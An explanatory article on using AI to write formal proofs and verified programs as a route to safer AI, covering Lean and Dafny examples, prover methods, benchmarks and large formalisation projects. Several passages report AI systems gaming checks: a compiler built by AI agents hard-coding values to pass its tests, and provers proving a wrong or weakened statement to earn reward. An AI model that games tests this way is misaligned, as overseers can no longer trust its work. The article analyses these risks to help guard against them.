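# Using narrow AI to build formal proof tools and verified software as a route to safer general AI

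## What is formal verification, and what is the proposal?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise written specification, with a computer checking the proof. Researchers have used it for decades on software whose failure would do serious damage, including an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols. Most engineers never use it, because writing the proofs takes rare skill and a lot of labour. AI systems can now write many of these proofs. A loose group of computer scientists, entrepreneurs and people worried about advanced AI therefore propose to make verification much easier, fix the tools that hold it back, and secure the software that society and AI research depend on before, or while, more general AI arrives. Some also hope that AI systems built only for proof could do some of the work for which companies are now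 building general ones.

### A program, its specification and a proof

The specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. The implementation is the program's code. A proof shows that the implementation satisfies the specification through a chain of logical steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

Take a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers. In the notation of Lean, a language that serves both for writing programs and for proving things about them, the function and a theorem about it look roughly like this:

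```
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_correct (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger
  split
  · omega    -- case a ≤ b: the result is b
  · omega    -- case b < a: the result is a
```

The top two lines are the implementation. The specification runs from the word "theorem" to the sign ":=". ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or", so the specification is that, for all natural numbers a and b, the result is at least as large as a, at least as large as b, and equal to one of them. Everything after "by" is the proof.

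In the proof, the command "unfold" replaces the function's name with its definition, and "split" creates a separate case for each branch of the "if". If a ≤ b, the function returns b, and the proof must show that a ≤ b (the assumption of the case), that b ≤ b (true of any number) and that b equals a or b (it equals b). Otherwise, b < a, the function returns a, and the same reasoning applies with a and b swapped. The command "omega" proves simple arithmetic facts like these automatically. These commands are called tactics, and each carries out one proof step or reduces a goal to simpler goals.

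If part of the specification were missing, a wrong program could still have a valid proof. Without the last clause, a function that returned a + b would meet the specification, because the sum of two natural numbers is at least as large as either. With only the last clause, a function that always returned a would meet it.

The University of Maryland course notes *Dafny Basics* specify the smaller of two numbers with two conditions: the result is at most each input, and it equals one of them. Dafny is a language in which the programmer writes such conditions next to the code, and an SMT solver (a program that automatically decides many logical formulas about numbers, arrays and the like) looks for the proof. According to the official Dafny guide, programmers then have to write bug-free annotations instead of bug-free code, which is an improvement because annotations are shorter and closer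 to what the programmer has in mind. The programmer still has to get the annotations right.

Specifications of real software can be almost as short. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes an AI agent that rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The agent also proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gibibyte, at any compression level, gives back the original. The theorem does not require the compressed file to be any smaller, so a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it.

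### What a test leaves open

A programmer who tests the function above runs it on chosen inputs, say 3 and 5, and checks that it returns 5. This test covers only that pair. If the code had a mistake that showed only when a is 70,001, a million tests on smaller numbers would all pass. Testing every pair is infeasible, because two 64-bit inputs have 2^128 combinations, about 3.4 × 10^38, which would take about 10^22 years at a billion tests a second. The proof covers all of them, and infinitely many pairs of larger numbers, because every pair falls under one of its two cases.

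Proofs about programs with loops or recursion usually also need induction. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (Dougherty, 2025) explains induction using the natural numbers, each of which can be reached from zero by repeatedly adding one. If a property holds for zero, and carries over from each number to the next, then it holds for every number, and nobody has to check them individually. The same kind of argument works for lists, trees and program texts because they are also built from smaller pieces. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, concedes that proving what an arbitrary program does can be extremely hard or impossible, but adds that lots of real code is simpler and can be handled mostly with induction.

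De Moura regards testing and proof as complementary, since tests find many bugs quickly and with little effort. His case for proof is strongest when code is written to pass the tests rather than to be correct. He points to a C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic produced in two weeks and which, by his account, hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. Any fixed set of tests can be gamed this way. His claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is too strong if taken literally. A proof rules out any mismatch between one program and one specification, but an AI system under pressure to deliver can still prove the wrong statement, or prove the right statement about a simpler program. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, Dougherty and von Hippel (2026) warn their fellow enthusiasts to expect both.

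### Who checks the proof, and what remains to trust

A proof assistant is software that lets people or AI systems write proofs as code and checks them step by step. Well-known examples include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. The kernel is the part that decides whether a proof is valid, and its designers keep it small. De Moura says it should be a few thousand lines, short enough for a person to audit completely.

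A Lean tactic can be an elaborate program, and users can write their own, but it produces a proof in Lean's core language, which the kernel then checks. For that reason, according to the Lean language reference, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system as a whole. Likewise, when an AI system writes the proof, nobody needs to know how it arrived at the result or to trust the company that trained it. As a further precaution, other programmers have written their own kernels in Rust and in Lean itself, which a presentation by Lean (2026) lists alongside the reference kernel in C++. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug.

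The remaining parts form the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. They are the checker, the axioms (statements assumed without proof), the model of the machine that runs the program, and the specification. Running even the toy function adds a compiler to this base, because the theorem is about the Lean definition, and the compiler translates that definition into machine instructions.

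Dougherty divides security failures the same way. Some come from a gap between specification and implementation, where the computer did not do what it should have done. Others come from a gap between the specification and the world, where the computer met its specification but the specification was wrong. A proof closes only the first gap. It also doesn't rule out leaks through side channels, physical traces of a computation such as its timing, if the model of the machine omits them. De Moura imagines an AI system rewriting a library for TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. The new code passes every test, but one branch depends on bits of the secret key, so an attacker who measures the running time could learn something about the key. Requiring a proof of constant running time would expose the flaw, but only if someone had included timing in the specification and the model.

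### Why the task suits machine learning

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) treats verification as a search problem, of the kind that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had mastered in chess and Go. A proof is a string of symbols, and with k symbols there are k^n strings of length n. Fifty symbols give about 10^34 strings of length twenty, and proofs about real programs run to many thousands of lines. Hardly any of the possible strings prove the theorem in question, but checking a candidate only requires going through it once and confirming that each step obeys a rule. The checker for Metamath, an older proof system, is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

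This lopsidedness helps in training, because the proof assistant can check millions of attempts without a human grader. It also helps afterwards, because a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. In the blog post *Prediction*, computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) counts proof-writing among the best applications of large language models, because if the model hallucinates, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Few other kinds of work have a similar check; nobody has a 300-line program that separates sound legal advice from unsound, for example. After each tactic, a proof assistant also shows the remaining goals and the facts available for reaching them. De Moura thinks this intermediate feedback matters a good deal for AI, and he faults solvers that return only a pass or a fail.

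All of this assumes that the AI system cannot change the theorem along with the proof. For high-risk cases, such as "unaligned AI", Lean's documentation advises users to write the theorem statement in a trusted environment and have a separate tool compare the submitted proof with it. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) describes the resulting division of labour, in which the verifier checks the answer and the human checks the question. He suspects that deciding what to ask may be the part people cannot hand over.

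### The proposal as five claims

In outline, a person writes a specification, an AI system produces a program together with a proof that the program meets it, and a small checker accepts or rejects the result. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, uses the word "vericoding" for this in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, in contrast to "vibe coding", where the user describes the program in plain English and gets code that may have bugs in it. Von Hippel, Henniger, Dougherty and colleagues (2026), in *How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis*, want AI to help with the specification as well. They write the goal as

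P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

that is, "P proves that S satisfies φ", where S is the software, φ a statement of what it would mean for S to be secure, and P the proof. The system has to come up with all three, and together, because φ speaks about the behaviour of S and nobody can draft it without knowing what S does.

The case for doing this rests on claims of very unequal strength:

- (a) AI can make proofs cheap.
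- (b) Cheap proofs can secure important software.
- (c) Secure software lowers several of the risks from AI.
- (d) Better proof tools help research on AI safety.
- (e) Narrow tools of this kind, confined to writing proofs and verified code, could stand in for general AI, meaning systems that can do most intellectual tasks.

The usual yardstick for (a) is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Kleppmann reports that as of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and that proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of C. His self-described wild guess is that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. For most software, bugs are expected to cost less than such a proof would, partly because users rather than developers bear the cost of bugs. If proofs became cheap enough, much more software would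 be worth verifying.

Claim (b) does not follow from (a) alone. Von Hippel and colleagues think proofs are becoming fairly easy to generate, but they still regard secure program synthesis as unsolved. People find it hard to say precisely what they want from a program, and everyday applications depend on databases, payment processors and other outside services that are hard to model.

Tegmark and Omohundro give a simple example of (c): if outsiders cannot break into computers, they cannot steal or exploit the powerful AI systems that run on them. Dougherty quotes a researcher who worked on AI control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are untrustworthy) and whose "survival plan routes through SSH a lot". SSH is the standard program for logging in to remote machines. Claim (c) could be true even if (a) were false, since there are other ways to secure software.

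For (d), *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* sketches a model that only outputs formal proofs. A mathematician would type in definitions, down to the standard axioms of set theory, but no proofs. The model would train by trying to prove or disprove random well-formed statements. It would then assist with research on foundations, which would not require it to verify any software.

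Claim (e) is that proofs and verified programs supply enough of what people want from general AI for them to do without it, which is a much stronger claim than the others. Critics such as Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, see a substantial gap at every step from a desired property to physical reality. The zlib proof also complicates the proposal. De Moura stresses that it came from Claude, a general-purpose model not specially trained in theorem proving, which is evidence for (a) and, if anything, against the need for narrow systems.

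Most of the people involved accept some of these claims and reject others. Kleppmann's post defends (a) and (b) without mentioning danger from AI. Dougherty works towards (c) but thinks that proving a neural network itself correct is a nonstarter.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers have long hoped that proof would make software reliable, and they have been disappointed before. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, admitted in 1995 that he and his colleagues had expected programmers to embrace these methods gratefully, but that most software failures had turned out to come from poor analysis of requirements or poor management.

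In 2021 Dougherty assessed whether formal verification was a good career for people who wanted to reduce existential risk from AI. He put the probability that it was not at between two thirds and three quarters. He argued that nobody knew how to specify a safe AI, and that an expert who built the right tool could not make the industry adopt it. His assessment excluded information security, so his later work on hardening infrastructure is less of a reversal than it looks.

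Tegmark and Omohundro made a far bolder argument in 2023, that powerful AI should run only as code that carries a proof of its own safety, on hardware that will not run anything else. Part of their confidence came from the pace of automated proving. A system from OpenAI had proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020, and one from Meta had proved 82.6% two years later. In 2024 the researcher known as Davidad and his co-authors published a framework called "Guaranteed Safe AI". *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (Von Hippel, 2026) describes this framework as one of the forerunners of scalable formal oversight, a term that Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined for using formal methods to audit what AI systems produce.

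Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, and that culture would soon hold it back more than technology. By then, a more security-minded discussion had begun on the forum LessWrong, where the sequence *Secure Program Synthesis* collects posts from 2025 and 2026. This discussion is more cautious in tone than Tegmark and Omohundro. Dougherty describes verification as one of several layers of defence, each imperfect. He and von Hippel say they keep working on the problem despite their own warnings because they can see what solving it would take: better ways of eliciting specifications from people and validating them, hardened proof checkers, and AI systems far stronger at finding proofs.

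## How does an AI system find a proof that a machine will accept?

An AI system finds a formal proof by guessing, having the proof assistant check the guess, and trying again if it fails. Early systems guessed one tactic at a time. Later ones wrote whole proofs, and in the largest projects of 2026 many copies of a model worked at once on different lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove a larger one). Newer methods build on older ones, and a single prover may combine several.

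### Choosing the next tactic

Tsoukalas, Lee, Jennings and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, turned problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, into formal statements for AI systems to prove. One of the easiest, from 1988, concerns composite numbers, meaning products of two whole numbers a and b that are both at least 2. The task is to prove that every such product equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive whole numbers x, y and z. Slightly reworded, the Lean statement looks like this, with a proof that follows one by OpenAI's model GPT-4o:

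```
theorem composite_form :
    ∀ a b : ℤ, 2 ≤ a → 2 ≤ b →
      ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
        a * b = 1 + x * y + x * z + y * z := by
  intro a b ha hb
  use a - 1, b - 1, 1
  constructor
  · linarith    -- x is positive
  constructor
  · linarith    -- y is positive
  constructor
  · linarith    -- z is positive
  · ring        -- the equation holds
```

∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there exists", → means "implies", and ℤ stands for the whole numbers, including negative ones. The tactic "intro" takes an arbitrary a and b and gives the names ha and hb to the assumptions that they are at least 2. The tactic "use" supplies values for x, y and z. Each "constructor" splits off the next condition, "linarith" proves simple inequalities such as a − 1 > 0, and "ring" proves the final equation by multiplying out both sides.

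A tactic-predicting model works on a proof one step at a time. It takes the current proof state, which consists of the available facts and the remaining goals, and assigns probabilities to possible next tactics. A search program runs several likely candidates in Lean and discards those that cause errors. The others lead to new proof states, for which the model again proposes tactics. These states form a tree with the theorem at its root, and the search succeeds when it reaches a state with no remaining goals.

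Such a tree grows quickly. The proof above has nine tactics, so with eight candidates at every step there would be 8^9, or about 134 million, sequences of that length. The search program therefore has to decide which states to explore first. GPT-f, OpenAI's Metamath prover from 2020, ranked them by the model's confidence in the tactics that led there:

score = log p(t₁ | s₀) + log p(t₂ | s₁) + … + log p(tₙ | sₙ₋₁)

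Here sᵢ is the state after i tactics, and p(tᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the next tactic in that state. The program always expands the state with the highest score. It must also distinguish two kinds of branching. If the model proposes eight tactics for a goal, only one needs to work, but if a tactic like "constructor" splits a goal in two, both parts need a proof.

In the 1988 problem, nearly all the difficulty is in the second line of the proof. A prover could put infinitely many triples after "use", and if it chooses a bad one, routine algebra afterwards cannot complete the proof.

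### Looking up lemmas

Longer proofs depend on earlier results, and a prover has to find them. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, has roughly two million lines, far more than early models could process at once. A model trained on an older version of the library may cite lemmas under names that no longer exist.

In *LeanDojo* (2023), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues dealt with this by retrieval. Their system turned the proof state and every available lemma into lists of numbers, arranged to place a state near the lemmas useful for it. It then gave the state and the closest lemmas to the tactic-predicting model. The system proved 51.2% of the test theorems with retrieval and 47.6% without it. On a harder test, where every proof needed at least one lemma that no training proof had used, it proved 26.3% with retrieval and 23.2% without it.

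### Repairing a proof from its error messages

*Baldur* (Emily First and colleagues, 2023) replaced step-by-step search with a language model that wrote an entire Isabelle proof at once. If Isabelle rejected the proof, a second model, trained to repair proofs, received the theorem, the failed proof and the error message, and wrote a new version. On 6,336 theorems, the best version of Baldur proved 47.9%, while Thor, an earlier system that searched step by step, proved 57.0%. Together they proved 65.7%, so Baldur proved about a fifth of the theorems that Thor had failed to prove.

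The 1988 problem shows why an error message is worth more than a bare rejection. Suppose a model begins with the obvious guess "use a, b, 1". The three inequalities go through, because a and b are at least 2. The last tactic fails, and Lean reports an unsolved goal that amounts to

a·b = a·b + a + b + 1

So the inequalities are fine, and the right-hand side is too large. With z = 1, the theorem's right-hand side is xy + x + y + 1, which factors into (x + 1)(y + 1) and equals ab if x = a − 1 and y = b − 1. The model changes one line, Lean runs the file again, and this time every goal closes.

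Real error messages are often less mathematical. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, from Anthropic, describes a case where Lean rejected a file because of an "Ambiguous term". Claude worked out that Mathlib uses the name Gamma for two unrelated objects, a family of matrix groups and a function on complex numbers, and that the file had made both available under the short name. It decided to either write out the full name or use a different notation.

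Current models call Lean as a tool and decide when to compile, revise and submit. Researchers used to report "pass@k", the share of problems a system solved within k tries, but a member of the Lean community (2026) pointed out that k is no longer well defined when one try can include any number of compilations.

More attempts do not always help. Meta (2026) reports in slides that some agents in its project to formalise textbooks failed by repeating the same strategy, which it calls "frontal assault". Others gave up as soon as they noticed that the library lacked something they needed.

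### Training on the checker's verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, receives a reward for the good ones, and changes so that good attempts become more likely. In theorem proving, the reward for an attempt P is 1 if the kernel accepts P as a proof of the given statement T, and 0 otherwise.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes the best-known example, DeepMind's AlphaProof. The team first trained a network on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib. This taught the network what Lean proofs look like. Reinforcement learning also needs many problems, and people had formalised far too few, so a language model translated about one million problems from ordinary mathematical language into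 Lean. It wrote many versions of each, producing about 80 million formal statements.

Many of these translations were wrong, but this did little harm to training. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. The kernel checked any proof or disproof it found, so the network could learn from the result. The search resembled that of AlphaZero, the game-playing program. The network suggested tactics and estimated how many more steps a state would need, and the search concentrated on the promising states.

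On the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the test. It generated a very large number of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and trained on them, which made its network better at that kind of problem before it returned to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. However, some solutions took up to three days, and people had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

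The reward is reliable only if the prover cannot edit T, add axioms, or use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Adding axioms could let it assume what it should prove. The checker must also be correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a Lean bug, since patched, that made it accept a bogus proof. Under these conditions, a persuasive but wrong argument earns no reward, so the reward is much harder to exploit than the opinion of a human or an AI judge.

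It doesn't show, though, whether T was the right statement. If whoever formalised the 1988 problem had written x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0 instead of the strict inequalities, then x = 0, y = ab − 1 and z = 1 would always work, since 0 + 0 + (ab − 1) + 1 = ab. The kernel would accept this proof, and the prover would receive its full reward without solving the intended problem. Reinforcement learning would even encourage such shortcuts, because they are the easiest way to get a reward. Mistranslations are therefore tolerable in AlphaProof's training set but not in a theorem that somebody wants to rely on.

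### Splitting a theorem among many agents

A thousand-page proof is too long for one attempt, so the prover needs a plan that divides it into lemmas. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) describes a platform on which many AI agents can work on such a plan without interfering with each other.

Their example is a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. Take a cube in n dimensions, which has 2^n corners, and select more than half of them. The theorem states that some selected corner has at least √n selected neighbours. The proof uses a matrix, a square table of numbers, that records which corners are neighbours. It needs three lemmas about eigenvalues, numbers that one can calculate from a matrix:

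- The matrix for the whole cube has eigenvalue √n exactly 2^(n−1) times, and −√n equally often.
- If one deletes rows and the matching columns from such a matrix, the eigenvalues of the smaller matrix lie between certain eigenvalues of the larger one.
- The largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is never greater than the largest number of selected neighbours that any selected corner has.

Selecting 2^(n−1) + 1 corners leaves a matrix with that many rows. By the second lemma, its largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the 2^(n−1)-th largest eigenvalue of the whole cube's matrix, which is √n by the first lemma. The third lemma then gives the theorem.

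On Prove2Me, an agent can submit this short argument, which Chen and colleagues call a proof-sketch, before anyone has proved the three lemmas. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas, and each open lemma becomes a separate problem, which another agent can prove or split further. Nobody may edit a statement once it is on the platform. As soon as all the lemmas have proofs, the theorem does too.

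The platform stores each statement apart from its proofs, so an agent working on one lemma doesn't have to compile the others. A submission counts if it proves exactly the stored statement, without placeholders or new axioms. Agents can also submit disproofs. During work on Huang's theorem, one agent built a sketch on a lemma that another agent proved false. The first agent then added the missing boundary condition and completed that branch. Every statement has a plain-language description, so agents can repeat the retrieval step on the library they are still writing and check whether a lemma already exists before they write it.

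Before work starts, people check the main statement, the definitions behind it and a list of milestone lemmas. They don't check the agents' other lemmas, because a badly chosen one can waste effort but cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. Chen and colleagues have good reason to keep these human checks, as they cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to their originals.

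Between June and the end of July 2026, contributors used the platform to formalise a textbook on bandit algorithms (methods for learning from repeated choices). Six agents wrote 151,000 lines of Lean in 13 days, using consumer subscriptions that cost about $400. An earlier project by Gloeckle and colleagues had used 30,000 agents to formalise a combinatorics textbook in 130,000 lines, at an estimated cost of $100,000. Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a 250-fold saving. The books differ, flat-rate subscriptions do not reflect the cost of computing, and the newer project used stronger models, so its platform may account for only part of the difference.

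### How far provers have come on PutnamBench

PutnamBench has 672 problems in Lean and is the most common benchmark for these systems. When Tsoukalas and colleagues released it in 2024, all the methods they tried proved less than 1% of the theorems between them. GPT-4o solved one of the Lean problems, with ten attempts at each.

Scores then rose quickly. According to Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*, a list compiled from published results, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. Hilbert, by researchers at Apple and the University of California San Diego, solved 462 with the help of Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a version built on a smaller open model solved only 88. By December, Wizwand listed Seed-Prover 1.5 at 580, or 87.9%, and AlphaProof at 56.1%. In January 2026, Logical Intelligence reported that its prover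 Aleph had solved 668 problems, and in August the company's *Aleph prover* (2026) claimed all 672. Both Aleph figures are the company's own.

The numbers aren't strictly comparable, even if every one is right, because some percentages are out of 660 problems and others out of 672, and the computing budgets differ enormously. Logical Intelligence reports an average cost of $74 per problem and a maximum of $1,469. An average proof took six hours and 2,538 calls to Lean, and was 924 lines long.

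The problems also changed. Within days of the release, members of the Lean community (2024) found statements that probably did not mean what their authors had intended. In some, a condition appeared only as the default value of an argument, so the theorem had to hold for every other value too. Two years later, Aleph still found 28 problems whose formal version did not match the English one. According to Logical Intelligence, its staff checked the corrections by hand and the benchmark's authors accepted all of them.

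Solutions to past Putnam problems have long been available in ordinary mathematical language, so a model may have read them. A new exam is therefore a better test. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's system solved 8 of the 12 new problems by the end of the December 2025 competition and the other 4 in the following days. Its proof of the first problem took 110 minutes and was 652 lines long. Lean now hosts a leaderboard of much harder problems, mostly theorems from research mathematics whose proofs are known but not yet formalised. Axiom Math's system leads it with 264 solved.

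### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer had found a serious gap in an earlier version. In September 2026 Anthropic released a proof that Lean had checked from beginning to end.

Claude followed a known simplification of Wiles's argument, so the mathematics was not new, unlike that in recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis. In outline, a solution to Fermat's equation would produce a certain curve. Wiles's methods show that the curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetrical kind of function, and a theorem by Kenneth Ribet narrows this down to a type of modular form that doesn't exist. Each step rests on decades of work that Mathlib mostly lacked, so Claude had to formalise that work too.

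Several early attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved the project to Prove2Me, where the agents could see from a graph which statements were still open. This suggests that coordination had been a bottleneck, but the comparison was not controlled, because about 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

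The successful run lasted 11 days in August. Dozens of agents, all running a general-purpose research model, produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per platform theorem. The final proof has 29,511 theorems on the platform and about 533,000 small lemmas inside the proof files. It contains about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib.

People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University had developed Prove2Me, occasionally set priorities, such as by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. The agents also built on earlier human work, with 106 files adapted from two previous projects, one of them led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London.

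Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after using an argument for a case that it should have calculated. Another agent did the calculation, found a counterexample, and rejected the lemma before any agent spent time trying to prove it.

The platform marked the theorem as proved, but this meant only that each proof was correct if the lemmas it used were correct. The team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform as a single project, and the build would have failed if the theorem had depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem's statement was the intended one, and a second kernel, written in Rust, accepted every declaration.

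Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, called the result "extraordinary" in a comment for Anthropic and thought it showed that such AI-written proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon". According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that the proof "hardly caused a stir" because people had become so used to AI progress in this area.

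"Robust" needs some qualification. Anthropic published an assessment in which Claude listed the weaknesses of its own proof. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of statements in other files. The named theorems are restricted versions that other mathematicians should not cite as the general results. Upgrading from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. This is a nuisance for a theorem, which stays proved and can still be checked in an old version of Lean. It would matter more for software, because programs change all the time and a person or an AI system has to update their proofs to match.

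### The Stacks Project

The Stacks Project is an open online reference work on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, and on the algebra behind it. Axiom Math's agents translated all of it, about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. The agents had to preserve the dependencies among definitions and results throughout the text.

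Ashwin Swaminathan of Axiom Math said that the result fills a major gap in formalised mathematics and gives researchers in algebraic geometry a foundation for checking new work in Lean. UA.News does not report the running time, cost or amount of human help, and it mentions no independent check like those on the Fermat proof. It quotes the mathematician Peter Woit comparing the Stacks Project itself, not its Lean translation, to Bourbaki, a series of books that rebuilt mathematics from its foundations.

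An outside check would be harder here than for Fermat's Last Theorem. That theorem can be stated in one line using only elementary ideas, so the final result would still have been correct even if Claude had defined some advanced concept badly along the way. In a reference work, the definitions and theorems are the product. Lean can confirm that all 16 million lines fit together, but somebody still has to compare thousands of formal statements with the text they are meant to express.

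## How is a program proved correct, and how well do AI systems do it?

Fermat's Last Theorem is already a mathematical statement. A program is a list of instructions, and someone has to turn it into mathematics before anyone can prove a theorem about it. This takes five steps:

1. Give the programming language a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does.
2. Write the precondition, which must hold before the program runs, and the postcondition, which must hold afterwards.
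3. Find an invariant for each loop, a statement that stays true on every pass.
4. Generate the verification conditions, logical formulas which together imply that the program meets its specification.
5. Prove these formulas.

One semantics serves every program in the language, and software generates the verification conditions. Most of the labour goes into specifications, invariants and proofs.

### From code to formulas

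A formal semantics usually treats the state of a program as a list of variables with their values, and each instruction as a change to that list. The instruction x := x + 1 raises the value of x by one and leaves the other variables unchanged. Even for this simple instruction, whoever writes the semantics must choose whether x is an unlimited whole number, as in mathematics, or a number with 32 or 64 bits, as in a processor.

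Tony Hoare introduced the standard notation for preconditions and postconditions in 1969. A Hoare triple

{P} C {Q}

means that if P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For example, {x ≤ 9} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10} is a true triple. To check it, one puts x + 1 in place of x in the postcondition, which gives x + 1 ≤ 10, and confirms that this follows from x ≤ 9. The resulting formula contains no code at all. A verifier can work backwards through a longer program in the same way, one instruction at a time, with a separate case for each branch of an "if".

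Loops need something more, because nobody knows in advance how many passes a loop will make. Hoare's loop rule reduces the problem to a single pass:

from {I ∧ B} C {I}, conclude {I} while B do C {I ∧ ¬B}

Here B is the loop condition, C is the body, I is the invariant, and ¬ means "not". If one pass through the body preserves I whenever B is true, then a loop that starts with I true also ends with I true, by induction on the number of passes. B is false when the loop ends, since otherwise the loop would have continued. To complete the argument, we also prove that the precondition makes I true at the start and that I and ¬B together imply the postcondition.

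A loop that runs for ever satisfies every triple, because a triple only concerns what is true after the code finishes. Proving that a loop terminates therefore also requires a whole number that gets smaller on each pass and never falls below zero.

### Binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part where the value could be. In Dafny, it looks like this:

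```
method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures r >= 0 ==> r < a.Length && a[r] == key
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
{
  var low, high := 0, a.Length;
  while low < high
    invariant 0 <= low <= high <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < low ==> a[i] < key
    invariant forall i :: high <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] > key
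  {
    var mid := (low + high) / 2;
    if a[mid] < key { low := mid + 1; }
    else if a[mid] > key { high := mid; }
    else { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The precondition, written after "requires", is that the list is sorted. The postconditions, written after "ensures", are that a result of zero or more is a position of the key, and that a negative result means the key is not in the list. The positions left to search run from low up to, but not including, high. In the list 2, 5, 8, 12, 16, 23, 38, with positions counted from 0, a search for 16 checks position 3, where 12 is too small, then position 5, where 23 is too large, and finds 16 at position 4.

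According to the invariants, every entry to the left of low is smaller than the key, and every entry from high onwards is larger. The proof goes as follows:

- At the start, low is 0 and high is the length of the list. No entries lie outside this range, so the invariants hold.
- If a[mid] is smaller than the key, so is everything to its left, because the list is sorted. Moving low to mid + 1 therefore preserves the invariants. The same argument works on the other side.
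- If the loop ends without finding the key, low equals high. Every entry is then either smaller or larger than the key, so returning −1 is correct.
- The number high − low shrinks on every pass, so the loop ends.

Dafny also has to prove that a[mid] never reads outside the list. That follows from the first invariant and the formula

low < high → low ≤ (low + high)/2 < high

where the division rounds down.

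Deleting the last invariant doesn't change how the program runs, but Dafny rejects it because nothing now rules out a key at high or beyond. So a rejection may be due to a bug, a wrong specification or just a missing invariant.

The formula for the midpoint is true for all whole numbers, but it can fail on a real machine. A signed 32-bit variable holds at most 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 2,000,000,000, their sum is 3,500,000,000. In a language where sums above the limit wrap around, the result is −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, and the program tries to read an entry that doesn't exist.

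Dafny's type "int" has no upper limit, so Dafny is right to accept the program. But the proof no longer applies if somebody copies the algorithm into a language with 32-bit integers. Testing would probably miss the mistake, since only a list with more than 2^30 entries (about 1.07 billion) can trigger it. A verifier that models 32-bit integers must also prove that low + high is at most 2,147,483,647, and this proof fails. The programmer can then either calculate the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2, which gives 1,750,000,000 without exceeding the limit, or add a precondition that the list has at most 2^30 entries.

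### Solver-based verifiers and proof assistants

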